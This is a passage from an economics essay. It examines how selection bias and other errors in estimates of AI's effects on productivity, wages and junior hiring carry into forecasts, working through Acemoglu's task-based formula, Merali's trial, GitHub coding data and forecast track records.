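Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their findings early, descriptive indicators, not causal estimates. Better exposure scores alone wouldn't change that, because the rival explanations all concern other characteristics of the exposed occupations. Records of which firms use AI would help more. ADP hides the identity of its clients, so the researchers can't add data on adoption, and other sources of adoption data have rarely included such detailed payrolls. The University of Warwick, in its summary of Lambert and Schindler's research, also calls for detailed data on AI use at work. Ideally, a single dataset would record each firm's AI use, remote-work policy and junior hiring. Economists could then compare junior hiring at firms that have the same remote-work policy but differ in their use of AI, though they would still have to explain why the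 firms made different choices about AI.

Researchers can test some of the explanations by following existing data series over time. If high interest rates caused the decline, junior hiring should recover as borrowing gets cheaper. If a single lasting drop in hiring in 2022 caused it, the gap among 22- to 25-year-olds should be levelling off about now, and a similar gap should appear among people in their late twenties as the smaller groups of recruits age. If AI is the cause and is still improving, the gap should keep widening, especially in occupations where people hand whole tasks to AI, including those that need no degree.

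If remote work explains the fall in junior hiring, firms that bring their staff back to the office should start hiring juniors again, even if they use AI heavily. A firm's reasons for ending remote work might also affect whom it hires, so the best evidence would come from changes in remote work caused by an outside event, such as the end of an office lease.

To estimate the size of the national effect, researchers need to find out what happened to the young people missing from the ADP firms. Census employer records cover most American workers and include workers' ages, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a study of such records that found a consistent pattern across industries. Settling the question would require frequent data on every employer, including each worker's age and occupation.

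## How biased estimates change forecasts of economic transformation

Governments and investors want forecasts of AI's effects on output and jobs long before anyone has such detailed data on employers, so economists build them from the estimates they already have. Forecasters multiply these estimates, including any bias in them, by assumptions about how much of the economy AI will reach.

### Krueger's premium and American output

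The computer dispute provides an early example. Oliner and Sichel (1994), in *Computers and Output Growth Revisited*, worked out how much growth Krueger's wage premium would imply if all of it reflected higher output. They used a premium of 15%, the top of his range. Between 1984 and 1989 the share of workers using a computer rose by 12.8 percentage points, so the extra output was

0.15 × 12.8 = 1.92%

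over five years, or about 0.38% a year.

Growth accounting, the standard method, multiplies the growth in the stock of computers by the share of business income that computers earn. It doesn't use the pay of computer users. Economists can't observe the income share directly, so they assume that a dollar invested in computers earns the same return as a dollar invested in other equipment, after allowing for how quickly computers lose value. From 1970 to 1992 the stock of computers grew by 27.6% a year, but computers earned only about 0.6% of business income, so they added about 0.16 percentage points a year to growth.

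DiNardo and Pischke compare the 0.38 with the 0.16 as a reason to doubt that the premium reflected output. The comparison is a little unfair because the two figures cover different periods. Growth accounting, the standard method, gives 0.21 points for 1984 to 1989, so the premium implied almost twice as much growth, rather than the more than twice implied by the 0.16.

The later studies that corrected for selection mostly put the premium between zero and 4%. At 4%, the same calculation gives 0.10 points a year instead of 0.38. The bias accounts for the difference, but the 0.10 figure still leaves out any gains that went to employers, customers or workers without computers.

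Growth accounting has its own weak assumptions. Oliner and Sichel estimated that adding software and the labour of computer staff roughly doubled the contribution of hardware, to about 0.4 points a year from 1987 to 1993. They also tried a gross return on computers of 81% a year, which a study of large firms had found, instead of the 36.6% that growth accounting assumes. DiNardo and Pischke had taken that study to imply about one extra point of growth a year, but Oliner and Sichel got only 0.35, because computers made up about 2% of the value of business equipment and buildings, too small a share for even a very high return to add much to growth.

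### Acemoglu's formula

The best-known forecast of small gains from AI rests on the same kind of multiplication. Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, starts from a result called Hulten's theorem. If some tasks become cheaper, the productivity of the whole economy rises by

productivity gain = share of tasks affected × average cost saving on those tasks

Productivity here means total factor productivity, the output that an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital.

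Acemoglu took the share of tasks from two sources. Eloundou and colleagues' ratings imply that AI could affect 19.9% of tasks, weighted by their importance in the economy. He assumed that firms would find it profitable to use AI for 23% of these within ten years, which leaves 4.6%. The cost saving also has two parts. Noy and Zhang's writing trial had found a 40% saving in time, and an early version of the customer-support study had found a 14% gain, which average 27%. Labour accounts for about 53.5% of the cost of the affected tasks, so the forecast is

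0.046 × 0.27 × 0.535 = 0.0066

or 0.66% over ten years. That is less than 0.07% a year. Acemoglu thinks even this may be too high, because the trials used tasks that are easy to learn and easy to judge. Allowing for harder tasks lowers his forecast to less than 0.53%.

Keeping the labour share at 53.5% and changing the other inputs gives:

| Share of tasks affected | Labour saving on those tasks | Productivity gain over ten years |
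|---|---|---|
| 4.6% | 14% | 0.34% |
| 4.6% | 27% | 0.66% |
| 4.6% | 40% | 0.98% |
| 20% | 27% | 2.9% |
| 20% | 40% | 4.3% |

Using the writing trial instead of the customer-support study nearly triples the forecast. Dropping the assumption about profitability more than quadruples it. Even the most careful trial would not reduce the uncertainty about profitability, because trials measure what happens when people have a tool, not how many firms will pay for it. The 23% figure also comes from research on computer vision, which has different costs from chatbots.

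The essay *Contra Acemoglu on AI* criticises the formula for what it omits. The headline figure leaves out tasks that don't exist yet, although Acemoglu accepts that new tasks could raise productivity and wages more than savings on existing ones. The figure also excludes any effect of AI on the productivity of capital. Both omissions lower the forecast, but no existing trial can supply the missing numbers.

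### From 0.66% to 20%

*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025) uses the same framework as Acemoglu with different inputs and forecasts a gain of about 20% over a decade, thirty times his.

The numbers came from a randomised trial with more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers. Each did a professional task either alone or with one of 13 language models. Pay per task was fixed, so working faster raised earnings per minute, which were 81% higher with AI. Newer models helped more, and each year of model progress was associated with an 8% cut in the time people took.

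Merali assumed that this trend would continue and used its value after five years to represent the decade. An AI user would then produce 1.813 ÷ 0.92⁵, or about 2.75 times as much per minute as someone without AI, a gain of 175%. The forecast is

0.199 × 1.751 × 0.57 = 0.199

Most of the difference from Acemoglu's result comes from two changes. Counting all of the 19.9% of tasks, instead of only the 23% of them that are profitable to automate, multiplies the forecast by 4.3. Using 175% instead of 27% multiplies it by 6.5.

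The second change overstates the forecast because the formula calls for a cost saving, which cannot exceed 100%, and 175% is a gain in output. Someone who produces 2.75 times as much per minute needs 1 ÷ 2.75, or 36%, of the original time to do the same work, so the saving is 64%. Using 64% lowers the forecast from 20% to about 7%, and restoring Acemoglu's profitability assumption lowers it further to 1.7%. The theorem is also an approximation that works best for small changes. If firms respond to a large fall in the cost of some tasks by doing many more of them, the gain could be well above 7%. For example, it would be about 12% if each task kept the same share of total spending.

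Merali assumes that firms will use AI wherever it can help, since running a model costs little compared with a professional's salary. But firms also have to reorganise work, check results and train people. To estimate how much such obstacles might matter, Althoff and Reichardt (2026), in *Task-Specific Technical Change and Comparative Advantage*, built a model of the American labour market. In it, workers choose occupations and learn on the job, and AI can speed up tasks, automate them or make them easier for less skilled people. In their middle scenario for AI progress, average wages rise by 28% if every worker adopts AI. When they added adoption costs, estimated from who uses AI today, wages rose by only 0.3%.

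That range is far wider than the differences between trials' results. It probably exaggerates the obstacles to adoption, since costs estimated from a technology's first years may fall as products improve and colleagues learn to use them. The effect on inequality was less sensitive to these costs. The ratio between high and low wages fell by 24% with universal adoption and by 15% with the costs included.

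### Savings on a task and savings over a week

A correct estimate can also produce a bad forecast if it is used for the wrong term in the formula. Acemoglu's formula uses the saving on the tasks that AI affects, while surveys usually report a saving averaged over all of a worker's hours, such as the 3% reported by Danish chatbot users.

Suppose someone uses AI for 10% of their working week and it cuts the time for that work by 30%. Over the whole week they save 0.10 × 0.30, or 3%. This figure already accounts for AI affecting only a tenth of the work. An analyst who uses it in place of Acemoglu's 27% therefore adjusts for AI's limited reach twice and gets a gain of 0.07% over ten years. Applying a trial's 30% saving to every hour of the week is the opposite mistake and overstates the saving tenfold.

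With the tools of 2024, reported savings of 3% for two in five workers come to 1.2% of all hours. Multiplying by the labour share of 53.5% implies a productivity gain of 0.64%, almost all of what Acemoglu forecast for ten years. Either AI already affects more tasks than he assumed, or workers overestimate the time they save, or much of that time doesn't become output. The Danish pay records can't show which explanation is right, because a productivity gain this small would be hard to find in pay.

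### Which way the errors run

Each weakness in the evidence tends to push a forecast in a particular direction.

| Source of error | Usual effect on the forecast | Where it enters |
|---|---|---|
| People and firms that adopt AI would have done better anyway | Too high | The saving per task, if it comes from comparing users with non-users |
| Researchers choose tasks that suit AI | Too high | The saving per task |
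| Workers and managers overestimate their gains | Too high | The saving per task, or the saving over all hours |
| Trials tested models that firms have since replaced | Too low | The saving per task and the share of tasks AI can do |
| Exposure scores contain random errors | Too low | The change in pay or jobs for each unit of exposure |
| Comparisons leave out effects on non-users | Too low | The step from AI users to the whole economy |
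| Studies end before firms reorganise | Too low | The saving per task and the share of tasks affected |

Any of these tendencies can reverse. Microsoft's comparison of Copilot adopters gave a lower estimate than its lottery did. Leaving out non-users hides losses among people whose work AI takes over, but it can also overstate the total gain when adopting firms win customers from their competitors.

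A forecast based on Merali's trial could be too high or too low. AI raised earnings by $0.83 a minute on analysis and writing tasks. On tasks that required several steps with other software, the gain was $0.18 a minute and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Applying the average to a fifth of the economy assumes that real jobs contain the same mix of tasks, and the forecast will be too high if they contain more multi-step work. But the participants used chatbots without the tools that current agents have, so the trial would understate what AI can do on multi-step tasks.

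The trial may also understate the gains from AI. On the analysis and writing tasks, the best models working alone earned average grades above 6 out of 7. People using those models earned about 4.3, no better than people using weak models, because they edited good drafts into worse ones. A firm that handed over the whole task might gain more than trials of assisted workers suggest, if it could tell when the model was wrong.

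In data on firms, the easiest error to see is the one in self-reports. In the survey by Baslandze and colleagues, executives said that AI had raised labour productivity by an average of 1.8% in 2025. The changes in revenue and employment due to AI implied gains of only about 0.8% in finance and other highly skilled services and 0.4% elsewhere. The researchers think revenue will catch up as new products reach customers, but exaggeration by executives would produce the same gap. Even the smaller figures may overstate the gain to the economy, because the firms that gained most had invested in AI to develop products or reach customers, and some of those customers presumably came from other firms.

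It would be a mistake to hope that errors in opposite directions cancel. Suppose the true saving is 18% and not 27%, because of selection, and the true share of tasks is 13.8% and not 4.6%, because better models have widened what firms can use AI for. The right forecast is then

0.138 × 0.18 × 0.535 = 1.3%

which is twice Acemoglu's. An economist who discovered the selection bias and corrected only that would lower the forecast from 0.66% to 0.44%, and move further from the truth. Better causal estimates improve a forecast reliably only if the other inputs improve too.

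### More code and slightly more software

Task-based forecasts also assume that faster work on a task leads to more of the final product. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) tested this for software, using public GitHub activity and Microsoft's records of which AI tools more than 100,000 developers used.

They compared three generations of tools: autocomplete, interactive agents that write and edit code alongside the developer, and autonomous agents that work on a whole task alone. Developers who adopted autocomplete made about 40% more commits, which are saved batches of changes to code. With interactive agents as well, the increase was 140%, and with all three generations it was 180%. But the developers worked on only 50% more projects and published only 30% more releases, which are finished versions that other people can install.

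The gap was widest for the smallest units of work. Interactive agents raised lines of code by 741% and releases by 20%.

By 2025, many developers who appeared not to use AI had tools that GitHub's public records don't show, so Demirer and colleagues could not use them as a comparison group. They instead matched each adopter with a similar developer from the same calendar week one year earlier, when fewer people had such tools. Both had to be active on the relevant day and have similar records over the previous twelve weeks, so that the comparison would not count the usual burst of work at the start of a project as an effect of the tool. The two groups had followed parallel trends before adoption, and the researchers also ran placebo tests with coding tools that don't use AI.

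Developers may still adopt an agent in the week they begin an ambitious project, and matching on past activity doesn't account for such plans. This would inflate all the estimates, but it would not easily explain why commits rose six times as much as releases. The finding that the effect is smaller for finished software than for code is therefore better supported than any single percentage estimate.

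Their explanation is that people still have to review code, decide what to build and prepare it for users. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between what AI produces and the human work that follows is 0.25, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. A simple version of their model shows how severe this is. Let A be the amount of code, H the amount of human effort on the next stage, and Y the output, all equal to 1 at the start:

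Y = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

The exponent of −3 follows from the elasticity of 0.25, and the equal weights are an illustrative assumption. If A rises to 2.8 while H stays at 1, output rises by 24%. If A rises without limit, output rises by only 26%, so once code is plentiful, nearly all further progress has to come from the human stage.

The choice between these measures matters as much to a forecaster as the choice between two trials. A 180% increase in output per developer is equivalent to a 64% saving in time, and a 30% increase to a 23% saving. Even 30% may overstate the increase in value. The researchers found more new apps in three of the four online marketplaces they examined, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not increased in any of them. These marketplaces don't include the software that firms write for themselves, which may account for much of the benefit.

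The results also suggest that some forecasts are too pessimistic. Autocomplete alone raised releases by 10%, and the effect on finished software roughly tripled as the tools improved. A forecast for 2030 based on trials of autocomplete would miss that increase, as well as the effects of any future tools that take over reviewing and testing.

### Rapid displacement and small gains

In May 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the news site Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years and raise unemployment to between 10 and 20%. American unemployment was then a little over 4%, so he was describing a rise of roughly 6 to 16 percentage points.

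Acemoglu's inputs imply that AI would save about 1.2% of all labour over ten years, assuming it affects 4.6% of tasks and saves 27% of the labour on them. Unemployment would rise by little more than one percentage point even if every hour saved became an hour of lost work.

With Merali's inputs, a 64% saving on 19.9% of tasks, AI would save about 13% of all labour. If nobody who lost work found other work, unemployment would end up within Amodei's range. Merali doesn't forecast this, and the trial didn't measure employment. But the calculation shows that much of the gap between the mildest and the most alarming forecasts comes from two assumptions that experiments on individual workers can't settle: how many tasks firms will hand to AI, and whether the people who did them will find other work.

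Estimates of AI's effects on young workers can show how much faster those effects would have to grow to match Amodei's May 2025 warning that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. In the payroll data studied by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, the relative employment shortfall among 22- to 25-year-olds in exposed occupations reached 19% in June 2026, having grown by about 4 points in eleven months. At that pace it would be about 36% by May 2030, the end of Amodei's five years. Reaching 50% by then would require the pace to nearly double. The comparison is rough because the payroll data don't cover quite the same jobs as his warning, and a relative shortfall is not the same as jobs eliminated.

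Accounting for selection greatly increases the acceleration needed to meet Amodei's forecast. Controlling for interest rates, remote work and education cut the estimated gap between the most and least exposed occupations by more than half. If AI caused only about 45% of the shortfall, its effect was around 8.5% by mid-2026 and growing by 2 points a year. It would then have to grow more than five times as fast to reach 50% on time. Whether the forecast implies a moderate acceleration or a break with everything seen so far depends on how one interprets the control for education.

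The forecasts of small gains and of heavy job losses could both be correct, because gains and job losses do not always rise together. An employer that replaces clerks with a system barely cheaper than their wages cuts jobs but gains little. A hospital that uses AI to treat more patients may gain a lot without reducing its staff.

Newer forecasts still differ. Baslandze and colleagues report that executives expected AI to reduce total American employment by less than 0.4% in 2026. They also cite Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, who used a framework like Acemoglu's and estimated that AI would raise annual productivity growth by 0.07 to 1.24 percentage points. Over ten years, that would raise productivity by 0.7% to about 13%.

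### How earlier forecasts turned out

Most errors in forecasts of AI's abilities have been underestimates. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of these forecasts in October 2026. Superforecasters, people with the best records of predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts did better but also underestimated it. Company leaders were a little too optimistic. Todd's rule of thumb is that what they said would happen in six months took between six and eighteen.

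Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026. By Todd's count, they reached $100 billion by July. Todd's own forecasts were also too low. He expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of extremely difficult mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but models reached 94% by September.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that forecasters were more accurate over a shorter period. The median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. Forecasters expected 60% on a test of simple computer tasks, and the result was 72.6%. Their largest error was on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, where their forecast was 20 percentage points too low. Forecasts for the next year can be close even if those for the year after are badly wrong, particularly if progress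 speeds up.

Todd scored forecasts of benchmarks and revenue, not of effects on workers. A model's score on a mathematics test can rise from 2% to 94% without changing accountants' pay. Revenue is a better guide to economic effects because it shows that customers value the product, but it doesn't show whether they use it to replace staff, help them or experiment. The superforecasters' mistake about revenue is therefore a reason to distrust low assumptions about adoption, but it doesn't directly support any figure for unemployment. Nobody has yet published a comparable scoring of forecasts about jobs and wages. That would be harder because test scores can be observed directly, while the number of jobs AI has eliminated has to be estimated, and selection can bias the estimate.

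### Why a zero through 2024 does not forecast 2028

Humlum and Vestergaard found that Danish chatbot users' pay had not changed detectably by December 2024. This is good evidence about 2024, but using it to forecast pay four years later requires assuming that the tools, the number of people using them and the organisation of work will not change.

An effect too small to detect in 2024 can still matter for later years. Suppose AI affected 2% of workers' hours in 2024 and saved 15% of the time on them, and that firms passed the whole gain on in pay. Pay would rise by about 0.3%, which the Danish study could not have detected. Its 2024 result is equally consistent with a 10% gain by 2028, if AI comes to affect 25% of hours and saves 40% of the time on them, and with a gain that remains too small to detect because the share of hours stays at 2%.

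A null result does count against forecasts that predicted a visible effect by the same date. Suppose an economist starts out thinking that rapid change and slow change are equally likely. If rapid change would have produced a detectable effect on pay by 2024 with a probability of 60%, and slow change with a probability of 5%, then finding nothing lowers the probability of rapid change from 50% to

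0.40 ÷ (0.40 + 0.95) = 30%

If rapid change had a 20% chance of showing up that early, the same finding lowers the probability of rapid change only to 46%. The size of the reduction therefore depends largely on what each forecast implied for the first two years, which most forecasters never stated.

Oliner and Sichel's work on computers shows that a well-supported estimate of a small effect can quickly go out of date. In 1994 they concluded that buying more computers and software, by itself, would probably not produce a big pickup in growth, because computers would remain a small share of the capital stock. Between the first and second halves of the 1990s, annual American productivity growth rose by about one percentage point. They later attributed about two-thirds of the increase to the use of information technology and the production of computers. Their estimates for the 1970s and 1980s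 may have been right, but the size and speed of the investment then changed, which no estimate of past effects could reveal.

Computers are only one case, and AI may not follow the same path. The acceleration in productivity in the late 1990s also doesn't show that computers caused the 15% wage premium Krueger found among their users in 1989, since productivity could have accelerated either way. A forecaster in 1994 needed to know that the premium was mostly due to selection and that firms were about to invest far more in computers, but wage data could help only with the first.
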